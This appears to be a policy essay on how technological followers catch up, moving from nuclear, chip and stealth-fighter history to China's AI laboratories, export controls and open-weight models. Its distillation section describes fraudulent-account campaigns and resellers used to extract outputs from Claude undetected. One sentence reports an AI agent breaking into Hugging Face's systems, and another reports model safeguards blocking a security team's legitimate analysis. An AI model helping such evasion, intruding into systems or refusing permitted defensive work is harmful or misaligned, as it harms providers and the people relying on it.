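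The Soviet physicists had a more advanced design, but the project's leaders wanted a bomb that was certain to work, so the team built the American one first. In 1951 the team tested its own design, which was much lighter and about twice as powerful. The United States had built roughly 200 bombs during the lag but did not use them to stop the Soviet program. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test. The lag did the Soviet Union little direct harm, partly because of American restraint.

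China had less to copy, but it tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first fission bomb in October 1964. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union about six. The Soviet Union had helped China start its nuclear industry in the 1950s, but it withdrew its experts in 1960 and never delivered the sample bomb it had promised. The central idea behind the hydrogen bomb was still secret, and a team under the physicist Yu Min worked it out in 1965. The team did know that a hydrogen bomb was possible, because three other countries had already built one.

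China tested its first hydrogen bomb more than 14 years after the United States tested its own in 1952. That lag was dangerous. In 1963 and 1964, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a nuclear weapon, but decided against it.

### Memory chips and mainframes

In 1983 Samsung decided to make DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Linsu Kim tells the story in *Imitation to Innovation* (1997), a study of how South Korean industry learned. Samsung bought a chip design from Micron, an American company that needed money, and production know-how from Sharp in Japan. It hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chip makers, and ran one team in Silicon Valley and another in Korea. By about 1990 it was roughly level with the leaders, and in 1994 it was the first to develop a 256-megabit chip.

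Samsung had to learn for itself how to mass-produce chips with few defects, and it lost a lot of money in the mid-1980s. The leaders then made it easier to catch up. Intel and most other American companies gave up on DRAM because of Japanese competition, and a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan raised prices just as Samsung needed income.

DRAM also suited a follower. A new generation came about every three years and did the same job as the last with four times the capacity, so Samsung could start on the next chip before it had finished the current one.

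In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to clone IBM's System/360, a family of mainframe computers announced in 1964. The choice made some sense because compatible machines could run the many programs already written for IBM's. But the first clones reached users only around 1972, and IBM had announced a successor, System/370, in 1970. Soviet engineers then copied that too, again years late.

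Soviet engineers cloning IBM computers could study the company's manuals and some of its machines. But IBM did not teach them how to manufacture the computers, and Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives. The program also drew money and engineers away from Soviet designs such as the BESM-6, a capable scientific computer of 1967. The lag did lasting harm, since the Soviet computer industry was still copying when personal computers arrived. Central planning would probably have held the industry back anyway, so cloning was only partly to blame.

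### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying advanced weapons has become much harder over the past 150 years. They compare Germany's imitation of a British battleship with China's imitation of an American fighter.

Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany caught up within three to five years, even though it had little more than a decade of experience building warships and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. By 1911 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign help. The steelmaker Krupp used its knowledge of steel plate to make better armour, and the chemical industry supplied better propellant for the guns.

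Britain kept improving its equipment for aiming guns at long range, but Germany kept pace. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit. By then, Germany's original lag was not a visible disadvantage.

China had far more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Between 2007 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also got hold of an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble fighters. Yet the J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior because radar could detect it too easily from the sides and rear, its engines were weak and its flight software still had problems.

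China also saved little by copying. The J-20 and the F-22 each took about 20 years from the start of the project to entry into service. Gilli and Gilli put the cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, although the prices they quote ($100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22) imply 16 to 30 percent. Both ranges are below the one-third that Mansfield's imitators saved. However, these are prices per aircraft, and a follower hopes to save mainly on research.

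### Complexity and tacit knowledge

Complexity is one reason the two cases differ. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

The parts must also be extremely precise. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to cut them. An imitator therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, which includes laboratories, test equipment, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. In 1906 a country with good civilian factories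 already had most of this, but much of what a stealth fighter requires has no civilian use.

The second reason is tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down. An engineer with 30 years in a factory may know that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. On a large project, thousands of people each hold a piece of this knowledge. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American stealth fighter, so a spy who recruited one of them would get only a small part of what they knew.

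Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. When the United States tried to reproduce a material for its nuclear warheads, it had few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Reproducing it took ten years and more than $90 million.

China's experience with jet engines shows that learning from a willing foreign supplier can take decades. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) reports that Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine in 1976. People expected production to start in about ten years, but the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. Chinese analysts concluded in 2017 that their country lagged in engines because it had imitated foreign ones instead of gradually building up its own knowledge. Any fast follower therefore risks copying for decades without learning to take the next step alone.

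### Criticism, and the J-20 since 2019

In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, raised several objections to comparing the *Dreadnought* with stealth. The *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain built one. Stealth, by contrast, depended on new research. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons, which also recombine existing parts, would be a better modern comparison. China has mastered those weapons more successfully than stealth.

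Farley adds that many countries could build cruise or ballistic missiles, and that whether they do depends mainly on whether they choose to. He also thinks Gilli and Gilli neglect export controls and patents, which slow imitators, and the legal arms trade, which may spread know-how better than spying does. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) also debated Gilli and Gilli's argument in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal as the original article.

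Farley had also pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that being second may be worth little. A stealth aircraft has to hide from radars that keep improving, so a small flaw can cancel most of its value. The last step towards perfection is also the hardest and most expensive.

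Political scientists most often objected that a determined government can copy anything. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that determination could not replace experience. China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion in a decade, but its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

The J-20 has improved a great deal since then. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* describes the current version as "technologically mature". China was building about 20 J-20s a year in 2020 and about 120 a year by late 2025, when it had at least 300 in service. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that in 2026 the aircraft began entering service with the WS-15, the Chinese engine its designers had always wanted. The WS-15 is more powerful on paper than the F-22's engine, but it has yet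 to prove reliable.

The remaining weaknesses include limited room for weapons, inadequate stealth from some directions and dependence on separate radar aircraft, according to *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower* (McCabe, 2026). In *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up* (Altman, 2026), Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, said the United States was probably still ahead in stealth, sensors and making the parts work together, but that China was "doing reasonably well". Kendall had seen no intelligence since leaving office.

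Gilli and Gilli were right that copying would be slow, though persistence achieved a lot, as their critics said it could. China needed about 20 years after the F-22 entered service to get a mature aircraft in large numbers. The United States stopped making F-22s in 2011, after fewer than 200, which gave China a fixed target. But the United States also went on to build the F-35 and start work on a successor to the F-22. The two countries did not fight a war in that time, so nobody knows how much harm China's lag would have done in one.

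### What separated success from failure

| Technology and follower | How the target moved | What the follower could study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship, Germany | Steady improvements to one basic design | Some intelligence and a British rangefinder | Level in 3–5 years |
| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union | The 1945 design still worked in 1949 | Detailed descriptions from spies | Copied in 4 years |
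| Hydrogen bomb, China | Any working bomb would do | Little, except that others had succeeded | 32 months after its fission bomb |
| Memory chips, South Korea | Fast but predictable | Licensed designs and experienced engineers | Level in about 7 years |
| Mainframes, Soviet Union | New families that followers had to copy again | Manuals and some machines | Never level |
| Stealth fighter, China | F-22 production ended in 2011 | Stolen designs and a crashed F-117 | Mature after about 20 years |

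Skill at home seems to have mattered more than access to the product being copied. China built a hydrogen bomb quickly with almost no access to one, while stolen stealth designs and a crashed aircraft brought only slow progress. Germany had Krupp, the Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Samsung hired people who had already made chips. Kim likewise thinks a company's ability to absorb foreign technology depends on what it already knows and how hard it works to learn.

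Catching up is easier when the technology is stable, but predictable change may be enough, as it was for Samsung. A follower that spends too long copying a particular product risks finishing after the leader has moved on. These six cases can't prove any of this, because they differ in too many ways and historians remember dramatic successes and failures better than ordinary results.

AI models are easier to copy than stealth fighters in several ways. A stolen model file runs as well for the thief as for the owner, given suitable chips, whereas a stolen blueprint leaves out much of what a manufacturer needs to know. Most followers can't steal the file, but they can distil the model by training their own on its outputs. They also find out within weeks or months whether an experiment has worked, and failures don't endanger test pilots. A slightly worse model is still useful for most jobs. Hacking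 may be an exception because a small advantage can be enough to defeat the other side, as with stealth and radar.

AI research involves tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. The quick imitations of o1 and DeepSeek's own inventions suggest that this has so far been less of a barrier than it was for jet engines. China's AI industry is closer in skill to Germany in 1906 than to the Chinese aircraft industry of the 1990s.

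Chips, like jet engines, require extreme precision and long manufacturing experience, so stolen designs are not enough to produce them. Alexander reports that China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production, which would be a normal delay compared with these cases. A follower can therefore be many years behind in chips even when it is only months behind in models.

A state following in AI also has a less predictable target than Samsung had, because nobody can be sure what the next important method will be or when it will come. A follower that only reproduces the last model could fall behind as the Soviet computer industry did. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their successors, could also let the leader pull further ahead while the follower is catching up. Earlier followers could take years to catch up without facing this problem, because technologies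 such as the F-22 fighter did not help design their successors.

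## What a follower needs from the leader: access and chips

A fast follower in AI depends on its rivals, much as Samsung did in memory chips. Samsung could buy its first memory-chip design because Micron, an American rival, needed the money. Chinese AI laboratories use answers from American models, American research, American-designed chips in China and abroad, and people who trained in the United States. The American government and American companies can cut off some of these much faster than others.

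| What the follower needs | Who can cut it off | How fast | What the follower can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from released models | The companies that sell access | Minutes for one account, much longer for an organised group | Resellers, other companies' models, human experts |
| Published research | The laboratories that do it | At once for new work, never for old | Other laboratories' papers, its own experiments |
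| Imported chips | The US government, or the follower's own | Weeks for new shipments, but delivered chips keep working | Smuggled, rented or domestic chips |
| Computing rented abroad | The US government, through chip suppliers | Days for new contracts, about three months for old ones | Data centres at home, small rentals |
| Experienced staff | Employers and both governments | Months or years | People who trained at home |

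### Access to released models

Distillation works only while the follower can send questions to the stronger model. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service. They can close an offending account as soon as they detect it.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study from SCSP, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, collects Anthropic's accusations that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody has independently verified these counts. They come from disclosures in February and June, which may explain why the Moonshot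 figure is far below the 23 million in a later news report.

The Alibaba figures suggest why distillation is hard to spot. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day, a number that a busy programmer might easily send.

Distillers can also hide behind "transfer stations", resellers that pass questions to an American model without revealing who sent them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes a grey market that sells access at a fraction of the official price. Such arrangements let a follower start copying a new model quickly. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

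American pressure on companies that distil American models grew during 2026. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese account, lists a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress and an arrangement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to coordinate their defences. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

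In September, US agencies published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distillation on an industrial scale. According to a summary of the advisory on the website TheNote, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

SCSP's evidence doesn't establish that much, and SCSP itself accepts that a shrinking gap doesn't prove distillation was the cause. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came more than a year before the Alibaba campaign, the largest in the study. Chinese laboratories may have distilled earlier American models in exchanges that nobody counted. The recorded counts are also a poor guide to who benefited, since DeepSeek, one of China's strongest laboratories, accounts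 for only about 0.3 percent of them.

American companies would have to stop nearly every distiller to stop distillation from helping China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can freely distil that developer's model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, another American think tank, argues that companies can't solve the problem without government help. Still, the late arrival of Zhipu's flagship model suggests that company safeguards have begun to slow at least one laboratory.

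Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation, even while it is available, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, AsiaOne reports.

### Research and staff

A laboratory can stop publishing its methods at any time. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

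The follower can still use everything laboratories have already published, and Chinese laboratories could keep learning from one another's papers. A company also can't hide an ability it sells to the public. Secrecy works best for methods that make training cheaper, because customers can't see them in the finished product.

Restrictions on staff work more slowly and could help the follower. The United States could refuse visas to Chinese researchers, and companies could sue people who take trade secrets to a rival. But driving Chinese researchers home would give China experienced people it now loses. A follower can also train its own researchers, though it can't quickly give them experience running the largest experiments.

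### Chips and rented computing

The US government can block new shipments of advanced chips by refusing export licences. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is elsewhere. US officials restated this requirement in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

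American policy has also loosened at times. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, set conditions for selling some chips to China, including that shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to US customers. The follower's government may block chips too, as Beijing showed by its reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200. It has some reason to, since relying on a supply that Washington can reopen one year and close the next is risky for a national industry.

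Some restricted chips seem to reach Chinese companies anyway. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes a deal for 32 servers with chips that the United States bans from sale to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

Renting computers abroad was easier than smuggling them. Hess (2026) reported on 6 November, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that US law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing time to Chinese customers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of that gap.

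The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running that many for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, which is fairly typical, would allow a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

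The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, and data centres that take on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets certain conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

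Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The limit affected new contracts sooner. In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information (*China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). At $7.19 per chip per hour, the late-November price given in The Business Times, $150 million would rent about 2,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year.

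Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add about three months to its average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The lag would grow further if each new model were also weaker.

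The new rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better engineering can make up for some of the missing computing power, though Zhipu has an interest in making that claim.

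The forecasts for both companies come from unnamed sources. The rule may change, and the public can comment on it until 19 January. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

An American company could also keep its best model for its own use. That would protect the model from distillation without the company having to identify fraudulent accounts. Competitors would also have less evidence that a new method worked, so they might spend more on failed experiments.

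When the leader delays or withholds a model's release, the follower looks closer than it is. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese lab matches it in December. The Chinese lab seems five months behind when it is really eleven. If the American lab never released the model, outsiders would compare the Chinese model with an older American one and might conclude that China had caught up.

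A company that withholds its best model gives up sales that could pay for chips, and another American company may release something just as good. Keeping the best models secret for long would therefore probably require a government order or coordination among the leading companies. A company can compromise by selling a weaker version and using the strongest one for research. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview for a few months in 2026.

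Some of what companies publish for safety reasons could help a follower estimate its true lag. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responds to a similar publication by OpenAI and records how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. The record leaves out the later reinforcement learning, so it would give a follower only part of the information it needs.

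### Chips against ideas

How much chip restrictions hurt depends on whether progress comes mainly from more compute or from better algorithms. Kaplan thinks recent gains have come mostly from better algorithms, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far fewer, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

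About 29,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, on the same assumptions as before. That is nearly 40 times the new limit on rentals, but a large country could assemble that many chips. Frontier training runs therefore seem more feasible for a follower than outsiders had thought. The follower still has to know the methods, and Anthropic has not published the details of its new algorithms or how much each contributed.

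Finding good methods takes computing power too, because researchers must test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the compute for experiments. A laboratory with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute would advance at about 35 percent of the leader's pace (0.1^0.45). To keep up without copying, it would need about 6.6 times as much labour as the leader. If AI did all the research, labour would depend on chips too, and a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips for both labour and experiments would advance at a tenth of the leader's pace.

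The formula is a rough guide, and it leaves out copying. Copying helps because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it falls sixfold each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong post, estimated an annual fall of 16 to 60 times. The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would have to wait to match a given model if it learned each new method immediately.

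| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Months until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 6 times | 15 |
| 16 times | 10 |
| 60 times | 7 |

The last figure happens to equal the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured. But a commenter on the LessWrong post objected that its estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of compute inefficiently. Later models could easily beat them on efficiency. If the leader kept new methods secret, the follower would also have to wait longer than the table suggests.

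Some methods are also worth less to a laboratory with few chips. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by four in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit grew steadily between those points, a follower whose run was a tenth the size of the larger one would still get a roughly threefold improvement. The disadvantage is modest for a country like China, but could be severe for one with only a few hundred chips.

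Losing access to both models and chips would hurt a follower more than losing either alone. CNAS notes that distillation saves Chinese developers compute, because American computers produce the training material. A laboratory that can no longer distil has to produce more of that material itself, just as the new rule makes computing power harder to rent.

### Denial and self-reliance

Critics argue that these restrictions make the follower more self-reliant. Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that chip curbs had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". Restrictions also give Chinese chip makers customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia, and those customers help them find and fix faults in their chips.

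DeepSeek, for example, uses Huawei chips to run its V4 model for users. But a Chinese technology blogger cited in a Lawfare article said the model handles only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and cash. If the blogger is right, DeepSeek's efficiency did not fully make up for those shortages.

According to Lawfare, Huawei's Ascend chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best, and most of them have historically come from Taiwan, in violation of sanctions. Past Ascend sales therefore overstate what China can make at home. Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. China has had almost no domestic supply of it, and its chip designers still depend on Western software. It is uncertain how many advanced chips China now makes without foreign help, but nothing in Lawfare's account suggests that China could soon replace Nvidia's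 chips.

A US government that expects AGI soon has a stronger reason to restrict chips than one that expects it late. Restrictions can delay a Chinese model within months, whereas China expects to need about ten years to match American chip production. If AGI arrives during those years, the restrictions will have slowed China when it mattered most. If it arrives later, they may have helped China build a chip industry that the United States can no longer cut off.

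Most other followers can't realistically build their own chip industry, even in ten years. They have to stay on good terms with a supplier, and that may not be enough. Brazil and Malaysia now face new licence requirements because the US government fears that chips sent there will end up serving China.

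## Releasing open-weight models to erode the leader's advantage

A follower that depends on a rival's models and chips can also try to weaken the rival. China's leading laboratories publish the parameters of many of their best models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. If these models are good enough, customers have less reason to pay for American ones, which leaves American laboratories with less money to develop the next generation.

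### Making the neighbouring product cheap

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When petrol gets cheaper, driving does too, and carmakers sell more cars. A company can therefore profit by making a complement of its own product cheaper, or even by giving it away. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this in 2002 as commoditising your complement. A commodity, such as copper, is much the same whoever sells it, so sellers have to compete on price. The blog post *China is open sourcing AI because the model isn’t the product anymore* applies Spolsky's idea to China.

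The newsletter A Letter a Day gives the example of Nvidia, which is investing $26 billion in open-weight models. Nvidia sells chips, and a customer who pays less for a model has more to spend on chips.

AI models complement the products of a country that makes robots, cars and machine tools. Suppose a robot sells for $20,000 and the AI that controls it costs another $10,000. If the AI becomes nearly free, the buyer pays almost a third less, and the robot maker can sell more robots or raise its price. The laboratory that gave the model away may lose money, but a state can weigh that loss against the robot maker's gain.

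Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a business analysis from July 2026, finds this strategy in a speech Xi Jinping had just given. Xi called for open source and said that AI was "moving from the digital world into the physical world", where China's industry is strongest. But German and Japanese manufacturers can use the same free models, so China gains an advantage only where it can build the machines that use them more cheaply or in larger numbers. A follower with little industry would gain less from releasing open models.

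### A worked example

Suppose an insurer uses the leader's model to process claims. Each processed claim is worth $10 to the insurer and costs the leader $2 to run. Without competition, the leader can charge up to $10 per claim, which leaves up to $8 for research.

A follower then releases an open model that makes more mistakes, so its work is worth only $7 per claim. It also costs $2 to run. Because any cloud company can offer it, competition keeps its price close to $2, and the insurer comes out $5 ahead on each claim. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal, which means charging no more than $5:

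highest price = price of the open model + extra value of the leader's model

| Value of the open model's work, per claim | Highest price the leader can charge | Left for research, per billion claims |
|---|---|---|
| No open model | $10 | $8 billion |
| $4 | $8 | $6 billion |
| $7 | $5 | $3 billion |
| $9 | $3 | $1 billion |

The follower earns nothing here, but an open model worth $7 per claim cuts the leader's research money by more than 60 percent. The damage depends on how close the open model is to the frontier, because the leader can still charge customers up to the full value of work the open model can't do.

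The leader could make up the loss by processing about 2.7 billion claims instead of one billion, and lower prices might bring in that much work. It may also have lower running costs than its competitors. Stratechery argues that the leaders have months to make each level of ability cheaper to provide before anyone else reaches it. In July, Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, while OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for its Sol model. But K3 reportedly uses significantly more tokens to do the same job, and it would be no cheaper than Sol if it needed twice as many.

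Moonshot's prices also rose as its models improved. Osaji puts the price of Moonshot's previous top model, K2.6, at about $1.71 per million tokens, less than a sixth of the $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3 is a very large model, so its running costs probably explain part of the increase.

### What the follower gains and gives up

A free model attracts developers, who may find its faults and adapt it to new uses. In early 2026, according to Brookings, developers were uploading to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more models built on Chinese models than on American ones. Osaji cites an industry estimate that up to 80 percent of developers who use open-weight tools start from a Chinese model. Once a company has built its software around Alibaba's Qwen, the next Qwen is the easiest upgrade. Free models also help small firms at home to adopt AI.

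Open models also bring China some influence abroad. In 2024 its foreign ministry announced a plan to share open models and technical expertise with developing countries. Even American companies may come to need Chinese models. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the safeguards on American models stopped the security team from using them to analyse the attack, so the team ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. But a downloaded model keeps working even if Beijing objects to its user, so it gives China less leverage than a cloud service that a government could order a company to switch off.

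A developer that releases its model's weights gives up most of the revenue from other companies that run the model. It also shows rivals how the model is built, and it can't withdraw the model or watch for misuse once it is released.

Rivals, including the leader, can use that knowledge. In the worked example, a published method that halved everyone's running costs would lower both the leader's highest price and its costs by $1, so its profit would stay at $3. If the leader kept such a method secret, its profit would rise. Open models can also help new American competitors. Thinking Machines, for example, used Chinese models to get its own reinforcement learning started.

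### Why companies release their models

Chinese laboratories would have reasons to release open-weight models even if they had no plan to hurt American companies. *American AI is locked down and proprietary* argues that chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with enough compute to train models but not to serve customers worldwide. In July, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't meet the demand for K3. Releasing a model's parameters lets other companies supply the chips to run it.

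According to the interview *Can open-source beat OpenAI?*, a good open model also helps a laboratory recruit, because researchers can see that the laboratory's work is strong. Some companies give the model away and charge for help using it.

Osaji traces Beijing's policy of encouraging openness to the 2017 national AI plan, which made openness a basic principle. Yet the search company Baidu kept its models closed until 2025, and opened them only after DeepSeek's R1 had caused a sensation. Competition seems to have influenced Baidu more than official encouragement did.

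Alibaba may be a better example of state influence. Early in 2026 it stopped releasing its best models, but in July it announced that its new flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, would be open-weight. Stratechery suspects that Xi's speech the week before was the reason. But Moonshot had released K3 only days before the announcement, so Alibaba may have been responding to a competitor.

### Whether customers still pay for the frontier

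Developers have moved a lot of work to open models. Their share of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 31 percent at the start of December 2025 to 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that Vercel, which runs a similar service, recorded 56 percent in August. Much of this work goes to Chinese models. Six of the top nine models on OpenRouter in mid-November were Chinese, and they processed almost six times as many tokens as the three American ones, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*.

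Spending has shifted much less. OpenRouter's customers still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. In the week of 9 November, closed models handled 27 percent of the tokens, so customers were paying roughly seven or eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Total spending had grown 8.4-fold since January, so spending on closed models had risen at least about sixfold, even if they had received every dollar in January.

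Customers seem to use cheap models for long routine jobs and expensive ones where mistakes matter more. In mid-November, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed nearly a third of all tokens on OpenRouter but accounted for only 5 percent of spending on coding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of that spending, at 22 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 10 percent, so a Chinese laboratory can also earn money from demanding work.

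The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent between January and November. Much of the fall may have causes other than price competition. Customers switched to cheaper models, and AI agents send the same text to a model many times, which providers can store and process at a large discount. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's price list, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open ones, with no measurable change in that ratio since 2023. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in the ratio of more than 20 percent a year. Still, there is little sign that open models have forced the leaders to cut their list prices.

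OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures leave out the leaders' direct sales and consumer apps, where American companies do much of their business. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers, so nobody knows what share of work open models do.

### The leaders' revenue in 2026

The leaders' revenue is better evidence of whether open models are depriving them of money, and so far it has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, extrapolated from recent sales, rose from $30 billion in January to $105 billion in August. In late November, Parekh put Anthropic's at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion, for a total about five times the January figure.

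Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45 percent in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames stronger competition from OpenAI and some unpopular Claude models. At that pace, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, and the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent.

Both companies might have grown even faster without Chinese competition. But Stratechery points out that demand for frontier models exceeds supply because chips are scarce. When one customer leaves for Kimi, the leader can sell the same computing time to another, so it loses little. Open models would do more damage once the leaders had spare capacity.

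The leaders have also committed to spending that assumes further growth. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About half falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue. Cheap open models could therefore cause a leader serious trouble just by stopping its revenue from growing. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) notes that Anthropic has warned investors its growth may slow sharply.

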